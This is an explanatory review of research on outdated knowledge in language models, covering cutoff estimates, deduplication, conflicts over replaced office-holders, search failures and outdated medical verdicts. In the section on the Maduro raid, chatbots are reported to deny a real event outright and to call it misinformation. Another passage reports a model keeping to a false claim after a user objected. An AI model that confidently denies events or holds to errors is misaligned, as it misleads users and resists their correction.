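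In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared official cutoff dates with models' performance on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. For each model, they estimated the month when accuracy had dropped to its later, lower level. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that level in February 2025, which matches its stated date for reliable knowledge and is five months before its training data ended. The plausible range for this estimate is July 2024 to April 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached its lower level in June 2026, two months after its official cutoff, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so four months after its own. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched its official date of March 2026, although Google warns that the model's knowledge in some domains extends only to January 2025.

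For newly published facts, the dates reported for these models are therefore about right or even conservative. The financial questions don't test which version of a frequently edited page a model knows best, so old copies could still cause problems that these questions wouldn't detect.

### Dating and reweighting the training text

Deduplicating all crawls together would remove many old copies, but it can also harm the model. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that deduplicating 96 crawls together deleted up to 90 percent of the oldest ones. The data left in those crawls was of lower quality than the data removed, and models trained on the full deduplicated dataset performed worse than expected. FineWeb's developers therefore deduplicated each crawl separately, so a page that appears in many crawls can remain in the dataset many times. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports that further deduplication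 of a manufacturing subset of FineWeb removed about 80 percent of its documents, including pages with similar meaning as well as near-identical copies.

Deduplication can also delete updated facts. An edited page may differ from the earlier version in only a few facts, and a filter that keeps the earlier version discards them. For this reason, *TiC-LM* (2025), which divides web text from 2013 to 2024 into 114 monthly parts, does not by default remove new pages that resemble older ones.

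Two recent open projects keep the newest version instead. *Olmo 3* (2025) groups near-duplicates and keeps the one with the latest crawl date, but it does this separately in each of 32 parts of the data. If ten near-identical copies were spread across those parts at random, they would land in almost nine different parts on average, and one copy would survive in each. A later pass for repeated strings may catch some of them. *K2-V2* (2025) compares documents across 99 crawls and curated sources, and keeps curated documents over crawled ones and recent ones over old ones. In principle this should keep an official Wikipedia dump over stray copies, so it is the more direct remedy. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not include either model in their Wikipedia test.

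Keeping the newest copy of an article works only if the copies are dated correctly. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, point out that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s. They trained twelve models on text filtered by crawl date, which guarantees that a model sees nothing later than its cutoff but leaves old text in place. If the newest copy is chosen by crawl date, an outdated mirror of a Wikipedia article that was crawled last month would replace the official version crawled a year ago. Dates on the pages themselves are no more reliable, because a page published in 2024 can contain text from 2001 (*DHPLT*, 2026). *It's High Time* (2025) surveys ways to estimate when a document was written, using evidence such as its vocabulary, archived snapshots and the first social media posts that link to it.

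A developer who knows the dates can give recent text more weight, most simply by leaving out older text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that models trained only on a recent window usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical papers better than models trained on all years up to the same date. They had no clear advantage on scientific preprints, and the paper does not recommend discarding old data. *TiMoE* (2025) trains a separate model on each period and, for a question about a given year, excludes the models trained on later text. This prevents anachronisms, but the simplest version gives all remaining models equal weight, so the answer to a question about the present draws as much on the oldest period as on the newest.

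Another option, tested in *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026), is to change the order of training. Zhao and Zhu generated biographies of 25,000 fictional people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024, then trained small models on these records in either date order or shuffled order. The models trained in date order did best on the latest facts and needed 27 to 58 percent fewer steps to learn a new one, but they forgot much of what had been true in earlier years. Zhao and Zhu also propose an arrangement that preserves stable historical facts while keeping current ones easy to update. All their records have reliable dates, which web pages generally lack.

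## Office-holders who have been replaced

A model may name a former prime minister even though its training data cover the successor. It may never have learned the new name, or it may have learned both and produce the old one more often. If it has learned both, adding a date to the question might be enough to get the correct answer, but otherwise correcting the error requires a document that gives the new name or further training.

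### Answering for an earlier year

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) studied which year's answers a model gives when the question doesn't mention a date. They had GPT-4 write questions from dated Wikipedia tables and kept 20,148 that had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They scored each model against the correct answers for each year. Meta's Llama 2, whose training data ended in September 2022, scored best against the answers for 2019. Two chat models, ChatGPT and Tülu 2, also did relatively well on earlier years, so the usual training on instructions and human ratings had not stopped models from giving outdated answers.

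To find out whether Llama 2 could also give newer answers, Zhao and colleagues finetuned it (trained it further) on 5,000 questions paired with their answers for a target year. None of these questions mentioned a date. The researchers wanted to change which answer the model gave without teaching it new facts, so they chose questions it could already come close to answering when the prompt included the year. The test questions came from other Wikipedia pages. Finetuning towards 2022 raised the model's score on that year's answers by up to 62 percent.

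Finetuning towards 2010 raised the score for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original. Training could therefore move the model towards earlier or later years, which suggests that its weights already contained answers from many years. Finetuning worked better than a prompt that stated the target year and gave five dated examples.

For some questions, the model's weights contain no recent answer, and pushing the model towards 2022 on those could encourage it to invent one. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried setting the target for each question to the latest year whose answer the model could produce. This mainly improved its answers for earlier years.

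The questions in this dataset had 15.6 different answers on average over about 21 years, so many of them concern things that change almost every year, while office-holders usually stay longer. The scores are also averages that don't show how often a newer answer was missing and how often it was present but less likely than an old one.

### Telling a preference from missing knowledge

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, made this distinction for individual facts. Their term for a model that can produce the newer fact but prefers the older one is parametric temporal conflict ("parametric" refers to the model's weights, or parameters). They compare a plain question q, such as "Who is the head of government of the United Kingdom?", with a dated version q′, "As of [date], who was the head of government of the United Kingdom?", where the date falls within the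 successor's term. The model is in conflict if both of these hold:

P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q′) > P(old | q′)

The model gives the former holder a higher probability than the successor when the question has no date, and a lower one when it has a date. The formal definition requires the successor to be much more likely in the dated case, but the measurements accept any margin. Because names differ in length, Hossain and colleagues compare the average log-probability per token.

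They also apply a filter to exclude successors the model hasn't learned. The successor's name must have an average log-probability of at least −3 per token after the dated question, or about 5 percent per token. This threshold is low, because a three-token name passes if its total probability is at least e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,100, and a surname is often easy to predict from the first name.

The data come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and cover heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Each record is a succession between 2010 and 2024 in which the outgoing person had served at least 180 days and the successor's term began within 60 days of the previous term's end. After automatic checks, 8,746 successions remained. Hossain and colleagues call these records "verified", which means only that they passed the automatic checks.

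The team tested four base models, which were trained on raw text and had no chat training. The table shows how many records passed the filter and how many of those were conflicts.

| Model | Records that passed the filter | Conflict cases | Share of filtered records | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.2% | 101 | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.8% | 248 | 7.1% | 2.8% |
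| Mistral 7B | 64.6% | 481 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 596 | 10.3% | 6.8% |

Hossain and colleagues then tried a different way of adding the date in the conflict cases, putting "In [date]:" before the plain question. This made the successor's name more likely than the former holder's in 61 to 81 percent of cases. An instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact did so in only 15 to 42 percent.

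### Activation patching

To see where in the network the date makes a difference, Hossain and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. At each token it maintains a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to that list. After the last layer, the numbers at the final token of the prompt determine the probabilities for the next token. The procedure has four steps:

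1. Run the model on the dated question and save the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the prompt.
2. Run the model on the plain question up to the same layer.
3. Replace the numbers at the last token with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Compare the probabilities of the two names. If the successor is now ahead, the patch has flipped the answer.

Repeating the patching at every layer shows how far the date's influence has progressed by each one. In the first few layers, patching flipped at most 9 percent of answers. At the most effective layer, it flipped 72 to 85 percent across the models. That was the 23rd of 28 layers in both Qwen models, the 30th of 32 in Mistral, and the 31st of 32 in Llama.

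These high percentages are less informative than they look because, in all four models, the band of layers where patching works best extends to the top of the network. Copying the residual stream there nearly copies the dated run's prediction for the first token of the name, and Hossain and colleagues had selected the cases because the dated run favoured the successor. The depth at which patching starts to work well, about layer 22 in the Qwen models and 18 in Mistral, is more useful. By then, the information that shifts the answer towards the successor has reached the last token. The experiment doesn't show where the model stores either name. Other researchers have patched models trained on artificial biographies, where they know exactly which facts conflict.

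### Pushing the model in one direction

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether a single change to the residual stream could have the same effect as adding a date to the question. They subtracted the plain question's activations from the dated question's activations at the best layer, then averaged the differences over many conflict cases to get a direction in the space of internal states. They added a multiple of this direction while the model processed plain questions, and compared the effect with that of adding a random direction of the same length.

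| Model | Date in front of the question | Patching at the best layer | Conflict direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61% | 72% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78% | 85% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 82% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 82% | 38% | 31% |

All figures are shares of conflict cases in which the successor overtook the former holder. For the Qwen models, the conflict direction is clearly better than a random one. For Mistral and Llama, the advantage is only five and seven percentage points, so the evidence that a specific direction matters is much weaker. The comparison also favours the conflict direction because Hossain and colleagues built and tuned it on the cases they tested. In a separate test on offices held out from building and tuning, it flipped 32 to 54 percent of cases.

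A push in a random direction can also reverse up to 31 percent of the conflict cases, so the former holder's lead in many of them is probably small. Under the four tests of stability, such answers might well change with a slight rewording of the question.

The conflict direction worked at least as well when the team added it near the bottom of the network, where patching has almost no effect, so the edit can't show that the preference is located in a particular layer. Hossain and colleagues present the edit as a research tool and say that putting a date in the prompt works better.

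### How often the old name wins over a known successor

The four models preferred the former holder in 53 to 54 percent of all records. A model with no information about either person should do so in about half. Many of the offices are obscure, and the dataset includes small places such as Fântânele, a name shared by several Romanian communes. For many of these records, a model with 8 billion parameters may have little or no information about either person.

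The result is also closer to a coin toss because an office with several successions contributes several records. For the United Kingdom, the rules would admit both the change from Theresa May to Boris Johnson in 2019 and the change from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer in 2024. If the question is who *is* the head of government, neither name in the first record is right, so a slight preference for May over Johnson means little. The 8,746 records concern about 5,450 organisations and places, so up to 38 percent of the records could describe a change that a later record supersedes.

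Demonstrated conflict accounts for only about 2 percent of the records in which Qwen 1.5B preferred the former holder, and about 13 percent of those in which Llama did. In the rest, either the successor's name failed the filter or the model still preferred the former holder when the question included a date.

The second possibility is common. When the question had no date, Llama gave the former holder's name a higher probability than the successor's in at least 53 percent of all records. Only 34 percent of records failed its filter, so in at least 19 percent of all records the successor's name passed the filter but was still less likely than the former holder's. Conflict cases make up 6.8 percent of all records, so the dated question reversed the order in at most a little over a third of these. Such a model may have learned the successor's name without learning when the change happened. On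 average, the dated question raised the successor's per-token probability by only 9 to 20 percent.

The figure of 61 to 81 percent covers only conflicts, and a case counts as a conflict only if one form of dated question already puts the successor ahead. The figure measures how often a second form does the same. It is good evidence that the effect of a date survives a change of wording, but it doesn't mean that a date would correct 61 to 81 percent of all outdated answers.

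All these results come from comparing the probabilities of two names that the researchers supplied. When the base models wrote freely, they often produced definitions or other text that named nobody, and no intervention consistently made them write the successor's name. Hossain and colleagues left out chat models, which are better at giving direct answers, because chat training would have made it harder to study what the models had learned from raw text.

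Conflict seems to be more common for prominent offices. Heads of state had the highest conflict rate in every model, between 6.6 and 23.5 percent, although the dataset contains only 183 such records. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier benchmarks built from Wikidata for concentrating on popular subjects that models memorize easily. Such a benchmark would probably show more conflict and less missing knowledge than this dataset, so no single rate applies to all office-holders.

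### Is greater exposure the cause?

The obvious explanation is that a model's training data contains more text about the former holder, just as it may contain more old copies of a Wikipedia page than new ones. Hossain and colleagues propose this but don't test it directly. They didn't count how often each name occurs in the training data or follow one model through its training.

Their indirect evidence is compatible with it. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for successions in 2020 and 2021. Writers have produced plenty of text about the successor after an older change, and the model may not have learned the new name after a very recent one, so conflict should be most likely for changes in between. But the offices that changed hands in those years may also differ from the rest in ways that could produce the same pattern.

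The four models mostly had conflicts about different offices. Before the filter for missing knowledge, 1,287 records produced a conflict in at least one model, but only six did so in all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193 of these records and the two Qwen models shared 38, which Hossain and colleagues tentatively connect with how recent the training data were. However, Mistral and Llama also had many more conflicts. If each model's conflicts had fallen on random records, Mistral and Llama would have shared about 39 and the Qwen models about 8. Both overlaps are about five times what chance would produce, so they give no reason to think that recency matters more than a shared model family.

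A direct test would need a model with public training data, such as OLMo, so that researchers can count the documents that mention each holder. If exposure is the cause, the former holder's lead should grow with the ratio of their count to the successor's, and it should shrink during training as the model is trained on more text about the successor.

### Using dates in practice

Adding a date to the prompt is easy and does little harm. In Hossain and colleagues' control records, where there was no conflict to resolve, the date left the preferred name unchanged 93 to 98 percent of the time. A developer could therefore add a date to every question without first identifying which answers are outdated. This is useful because the team's probe for detecting conflicts performed close to chance.

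But the experiment used a date from the successor's term, and you can't choose such a date without knowing roughly when the change happened. A chat system can only add today's date, which may be later than anything in the model's training data. Hossain and colleagues did not test that. Their instruction to give the current fact is closer to what an ordinary user would write, but it worked much less well than adding the date.

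### A change after the training cutoff

Prompting cannot recover a name the model had no chance to learn. On 3 January 2026, United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a raid on Caracas. Sullivan (2026), in *Trump says U.S. used ‘discombobulator’ weapon in Maduro raid*, reports that Maduro was in New York two days later for a federal court appearance.

Within hours of the raid, WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture, according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), a CJR article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation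 or hypothetical scenarios.

A model with a 2024 cutoff could only have stored the outdated fact, but denying the capture was a further mistake. Its training data ended 16 months earlier, so it had no evidence about whether the capture had happened the night before.

The Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January. This time the system searched the web and answered correctly. Since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, CJR concludes that inconsistent decisions about when to search caused the failure. Because searching is slow and costly, chatbots use an automatic process to decide which questions need it. Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to the answer.

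WIRED called the wrong answers expected behaviour for systems with a training cutoff, while CJR regards them as a product defect, because the companies advertise web search as the way to keep answers current. These views are compatible on the cause, since the cutoff explains why the stored answer was wrong and the failure to search explains why users saw it. CJR's evidence is thin, though, as it consists of one prompt on two dates. By 5 January, a search could find much more news, and OpenAI could have adjusted the system.

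Models can keep repeating such an error when a user objects. On 6 January, the philosopher Brian Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize. *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) recounts that the model persisted in a false claim about the prize. This is only one conversation, but it shows why a user who knows the news may still fail to correct a model that relies on its stored knowledge.

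A model can decline to answer questions about a period it knows nothing about, rather than deny what happened. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, refusal rates for events after a model's last drop in performance ranged from 13 percent for Gemma 3 4B to 99 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They attribute the difference to how developers train models to handle uncertainty.

### Searching only when the question suggests it

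A user who asks about Maduro's capture mentions the event, but other requests depend on a recent change that the user doesn't mention. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight leading models with web search on two kinds of change that happened after the models' training cutoffs, the death of a public figure and the end of a term of office.

The researchers wrote a direct and an indirect question for each event. For example, Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris in March 2026. The direct question asks whether she is currently mayor. The indirect one asks which leaders of major European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities at a summit on the "15-minute city", an idea associated with her. The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model recommended the person in every one of several attempts with search switched off. If the name then disappeared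 when search was on, the model had probably retrieved information about the change.

When asked directly at high reasoning effort, the models almost always found the change. With each company's own search system, accuracy on indirect questions about office-holders was a median of 15 percentage points lower than on direct ones at high effort, and 18.7 points lower at low effort. For deaths, the gaps were 27.5 and 40.5 points. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check office-holders more readily because offices change hands routinely.

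In a second setup, where all models used the same search tool, the researchers could read every search. For office-holders, a median of half the failures occurred because the model never searched for whether the person still held the post, and the rest had other causes, such as finding the change and failing to act on it. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest accuracy on indirect questions about deaths, and at high effort it did not search on 23 percent of them. When it searched as often as the other models, it was nearly as accurate. On office-holders it came within three points of the best model. GPT-5.4 did not search on 58.5 percent of the questions about deaths at low effort, but at high effort it searched on 97.5 percent of them and outperformed all the others.

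The stored answer can thus influence a response even when the model has access to current information. A model that has stored Hidalgo as the mayor will recommend her without checking unless it allows for the possibility that this answer is out of date.

### When supplied text prevails over a stored answer

A successful search puts current text into the prompt, where it can conflict with what the model has stored. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) studied such conflicts in 31 models by contradicting well-known facts. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the stored answer to 30 percent of the questions about capitals, 58 percent about official languages and 7 percent about company headquarters. The low figures are partly due to small models, which often couldn't answer even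 without the false statement.

Larger models tended to keep their stored answers more often. Seventeen of the 31 models also kept them more often on questions about countries that people write about more, which suggests that frequent facts are harder to override. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, did not show this relationship. Fouilhé and colleagues think either that a model trained on 36 trillion tokens may store even rare facts firmly, or that their estimate of word frequency doesn't match its undisclosed training data.

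The format of the prompt mattered at least as much as the fact itself. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of stored answers by 95 percentage points. Chat training had no consistent effect, making stored answers less common in the Qwen3 models and more common in the Instruct versions of Ministral. In every model, replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made the model follow the supplied claim more often, by a median of 19 points. A news report about a new office-holder is more like such a passage than an isolated sentence, so models should have a good chance of following it over the stored answer.

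Capitals rarely change, however, and researchers disagree about whether facts that do change are easier or harder to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, on the DynamicQA dataset, supplied text was less persuasive for facts that change regularly than for facts that never change. Experiments with another dataset, MULAN, led to the opposite conclusion. Dey, Ounis and colleagues point out in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) that DynamicQA measures how far supplied text shifts the model's probabilities, whereas MULAN counts how often it changes the answer. The two measures can give different results. For example, a document that lowers the old name's probability from 95 to 55 percent has a large effect without changing the most likely answer, while a fall from 52 to 48 percent may be enough to change it.

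The most direct evidence on how models use current documents comes from *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026), which covers 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where an official source had reversed an earlier position. In one, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled a doctrine under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. When four open models were given a document with the current position, they followed it in 97 to 100 percent of trials. None of the cases concerns office-holders, but if the result carries over, a model that finds one clear and current statement about who holds an office will usually use it.

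### When outdated text overturns a correct answer

The same readiness to follow documents causes errors when the document is out of date. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly without a document, then added a genuine document that supported the outdated answer. Each document stated the year it came from. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30 percent of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37 percent.

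These rates rose to 66 and 75 percent when the models were instructed to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. The higher figures are weaker evidence of poor judgement, because the models were following instructions. Better knowledge did not protect models from outdated documents. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 percent of the questions correctly on its own, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine.

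A search about a replaced office-holder will often return both names, since articles about the former holder remain online. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar mix of current and outdated information. Models were given numbered statements and told that a higher number meant a newer statement, which replaced any older one it contradicted. In one condition, the model saw the newest statement about a subject and three unrelated ones. In the other, an outdated statement about the subject took the place of one unrelated statement. Accuracy on 74 questions fell from 100 to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100 to 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. All 50 new errors across the two models repeated the outdated statement.

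The invented updates in this test may make outdated statements seem to influence the model more than they do. One set of statements first correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, then later names Thomas Kyd. The outdated statement therefore often agrees with what the model learned in training, and both compete with the update. The same would happen if a model had learned the name of a former prime minister in training and was then given an old article containing it, but Poikarayil and colleagues can't tell how much of the effect comes from the statement and how much from stored knowledge.

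Models could in principle avoid these errors by using the dates on documents. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 of their cases. They gave a model the same old document twice and changed only the stated date of the question, so that the document was still valid on one date and superseded on the other. The models changed their answers only a little. When the prompt also stated when the old position had stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

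The large models can evidently compare two dates, but a document's date doesn't show when its content stopped being true. An article from 2023 that calls Rishi Sunak prime minister was correct until July 2024, but nothing in the article gives that date. A page that lists the start and end of each term would supply it.

Search systems can also try to keep outdated documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by recency as well as relevance, which reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when documents had no dates, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. Dates on web pages are often missing or misleading, so ranking by recency is least dependable on the open web, where a chatbot looks for the name of a new office-holder.

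## Medical conclusions that later reviews changed

Medical conclusions usually change gradually, as new trials strengthen or weaken the case for a treatment, and the old conclusions stay in journals and on health websites. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested whether language models still give conclusions that later reviews have changed.

### Reviews with a changed verdict

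A systematic review gathers the studies on one medical question, judges their quality and draws an overall conclusion. The best-known publisher of such reviews is Cochrane, an international organisation whose authors update many of them as new evidence appears. Vladika and colleagues collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and had GPT-4o mini turn each abstract into a question and a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked 100 at random and found 95 percent of the questions and 92 percent of the verdicts correct.

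Most of the reviews had never been updated. The rest formed 1,535 groups, each with at least two reviews of the same question, and in 512 groups the verdict had changed. These 512 questions make up a second dataset, MedChangeQA, which records the latest verdict and the most recent outdated one for each question. The annotators checked all these verdicts by hand.

One of the questions is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers said that large, properly randomised studies were still needed, so the verdict was "not enough information". By 2019 they had concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk, so the verdict changed to "supported". They also said that the benefit may be small and that doctors must weigh it against growing resistance to the drugs.

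Vladika and colleagues asked eight models the questions at temperature zero, without giving them any documents. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32.0 to 40.6 percent of their answers, and the researchers concluded that all eight had memorised outdated medical knowledge. Each model answered each question once, in one wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether these errors would persist if the questions were repeated or reworded.

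### How much of this is chance?

A model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would give the outdated one a third of the time. OLMo 2 and Llama 3.3 gave it slightly less often than that, and DeepSeek-V3 gave it most often, at only seven percentage points above chance.

A model could also produce such figures by favoring one verdict regardless of the question, because the three verdicts aren't equally common. "Not enough information" accounts for 237 of the 512 outdated verdicts but only 160 of the latest ones. The table shows how a model would score if it gave the same verdict to every question.

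| Verdict given to every question | Matches the outdated verdict | Matches the latest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Refuted | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Not enough information | 46.3% | 31.3% |

All eight models fall between 24 and 46 percent, so some mix of habits could explain any of their results even if the models remembered no old reviews.

Vladika and colleagues also report macro-averaged recall, which is a fairer measure. Recall for a verdict is the share of questions where that verdict counts as correct on which the model gave it, and the macro-average is the mean across the three verdicts. A model whose answers are unrelated to the questions has an expected score of one third, however often it gives each verdict.

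| Model | Answers with the outdated verdict | Recall of outdated verdicts | Recall of latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 38.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 39.8% | 34.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 37.1% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 36.6% | 39.3% |
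| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |

Six models match the outdated verdicts better than the latest ones, by two to six points. Llama 3.3 clearly does better on the latest verdicts, and OLMo 2 does about equally well on both. With 512 questions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of three or four points. The results are therefore some evidence that most of these models lean towards older conclusions, but much weaker evidence than "32 to 41 percent outdated answers" suggests.

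The verdict "not enough information" can also be misread. When GPT-4o mini labelled the reviews, it was told to choose "supported" or "refuted" even if the reviewers had low certainty. The models under test were not told this, and their prompts invited them to say when evidence was insufficient. A model that had learned the 2019 review of antibiotics, which hedged its findings with "may reduce" and "may be small", could reasonably answer "not enough information" and appear to be repeating the 2011 review.

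Models may not often be too cautious, however. *MedREQAL* (2024), which describes a smaller predecessor of the same dataset, reports that models struggle to conclude that the evidence is insufficient. A breakdown of the answers by verdict would help settle this, but Vladika and colleagues don't provide one.

The explanations that models give with their verdicts are sometimes better evidence of reliance on an old review than the verdicts alone. A 2014 Cochrane review found that probiotics prevent a severe bowel disease in premature babies, but the 2023 update called for more large trials. Mistral answered "supported" and cited "a Cochrane review from 2014", so there is little doubt that it was relying on the old review. Vladika and colleagues read many answers and say that outdated references were the most common explanation for wrong verdicts, but they give no count.

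In 2006, reviewers found very little evidence on whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria, and in 2019 they concluded that doing so is beneficial. Llama 3.3 answered "refuted", a verdict that neither review reached. Vladika and colleagues describe this answer as outdated, but it may be a confabulation, meaning a wrong answer that matches no past or present version of the fact.

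### Why older findings collect more mentions

A review from 2005 has had nearly twenty years to appear in other papers, news reports and health websites, and most of those pages stay online after the review is updated. If the 2011 and 2019 reviews of antibiotics gathered mentions at the same steady rate, and writers switched to the new one as soon as it appeared, then by the end of 2023 there would be eight years of text about the old conclusion and less than five about the new one. The imbalance would be larger if some writers kept citing the old review. Models tend to recall frequent claims better, so they would recall the old conclusion better than the new one.

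Vladika and colleagues looked for this imbalance in Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens that they describe as OLMo 2's training corpus. They used Infini-gram, a tool that counts exact phrases, to search for the title of every review in MedRevQA. The mean and median number of occurrences both fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones.

The title counts support the idea that findings accumulate mentions as they age, but they don't compare old and new conclusions on the same question. An updated Cochrane review usually keeps its title, so the counts can't separate the 2011 version from the 2019 one, and a title doesn't include the reviewers' conclusion. The counts also come from the training data of OLMo 2, one of the two models that showed no preference for outdated conclusions. If more mentions of older reviews were enough to make a model repeat their conclusions,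 OLMo 2 should have done so.

As with office-holders, a direct test would count the passages in the training data that support each competing answer.

The models' accuracy on the full dataset offers some indirect support. Vladika and colleagues averaged the scores of five models by the year of the review, and every year after 2016 had a lower average than any year before 2016. A shortage of text about newer findings could explain the decline, although newer reviews may also address harder or narrower questions. The 2023 cutoff of the models' training data can't explain it, because the decline began years earlier.

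### Guidelines from a named year

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied clinical guidelines, which are professional societies' recommendations to doctors. They collected over 20,000 candidate articles from a public archive, used language models to link successive guidelines on the same topic by the same organisation, and looked for recommendations that had changed substantially. In 2024, for example, the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity began to require a waist measurement or another measure of body fat, in addition to body mass index, to diagnose obesity.

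The team built 721 multiple-choice questions from these changes. Each describes a patient and names a guideline and its year. The options are the newer recommendation, the older one, two plausible alternatives that appear in neither guideline, and "I don't know".

When the question named the newer guideline, GPT-5 chose the newer recommendation 70.7 percent of the time, the older one 15.1 percent, and the two alternatives together 2.9 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 54.9, 25.3 and 14.0 percent. All 14 models chose the older recommendation more than twice as often as the average alternative. This is stronger evidence than MedChangeQA provides that models choose outdated medical advice more often than other wrong answers, because MedChangeQA has no comparable control. The difference may be partly due to older recommendations being plausible, since they were once accepted practice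 and would be sensible guesses for a model that had learned neither guideline.

Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to the year of the older guideline, which made the older recommendation correct. Accuracy fell to between 25 and 54 percent of its previous level, depending on the model. In one comparison, GPT-5 correctly answered 79.7 percent of the questions about newer guidelines and 37.7 percent of those about older ones.

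This seems to contradict *Facts Fade Fast*, because the models appear to do better on the new advice than on the old. Guan and colleagues suggest that models may lose historical knowledge during training. A simpler possibility is that a model tends to give the same answer to a medical question, mostly regardless of the year. If that answer is the newer recommendation, the model will do well on the original questions and badly on the historical ones, even if it could produce the older recommendation in another context.

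A further experiment gives some support to this explanation. For topics with exactly two guideline versions, the team asked each model whether it agreed with the old statement and with the new one, based on the latest guideline available in a given year, and repeated this for every year from 2000 to 2026. A model that places guidelines correctly in time should switch from the old statement to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5 did so in 3.6 percent of cases, and the three smaller models never did.

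In 9 to 22 percent of cases, a model accepted the new statement and rejected the old one for every year. The reverse pattern, accepting the old statement and rejecting the new one for every year, most closely matches a stable false belief. It occurred in none of GPT-5's cases, 5.5 percent of GPT-4.1's and 12.7 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's. Judging by the percentages, there were only 55 cases, so 12.7 percent is seven cases.

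Most of the other answers changed irregularly from year to year. GPT-5 was inconsistent in 78 percent of cases, but one stray answer among the 54 for each case may be enough to make it count as inconsistent. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, agreed with both statements in every year in over half of its cases. An experimenter who showed it only the outdated statement would have mistaken this agreement for a belief.

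Guan and colleagues also found that accuracy on the newer recommendations fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, without a sharp drop at the training cutoff. Like Vladika and colleagues, they suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training data, but they didn't count how often it appears.

### When a high score means outdated knowledge

Medical tests for language models go out of date too. For *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), experts compared part of an older test, MedGUIDE, with the latest American cancer guidelines. They found that 92.2 percent of the questions on the main type of liver cancer still agreed with current guidance, but only 43.8 percent of those on non-small-cell lung cancer did. The lung cancer guideline has four to six new versions a year.

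About 44 percent of the answers in the lung cancer key are still valid, so a fully up-to-date model should score about that. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 82.1 percent. Even if Gemini matched the key on every question that was still valid, it must have given the outdated answer to at least 41 percent of all the questions, or nearly three quarters of the outdated ones.

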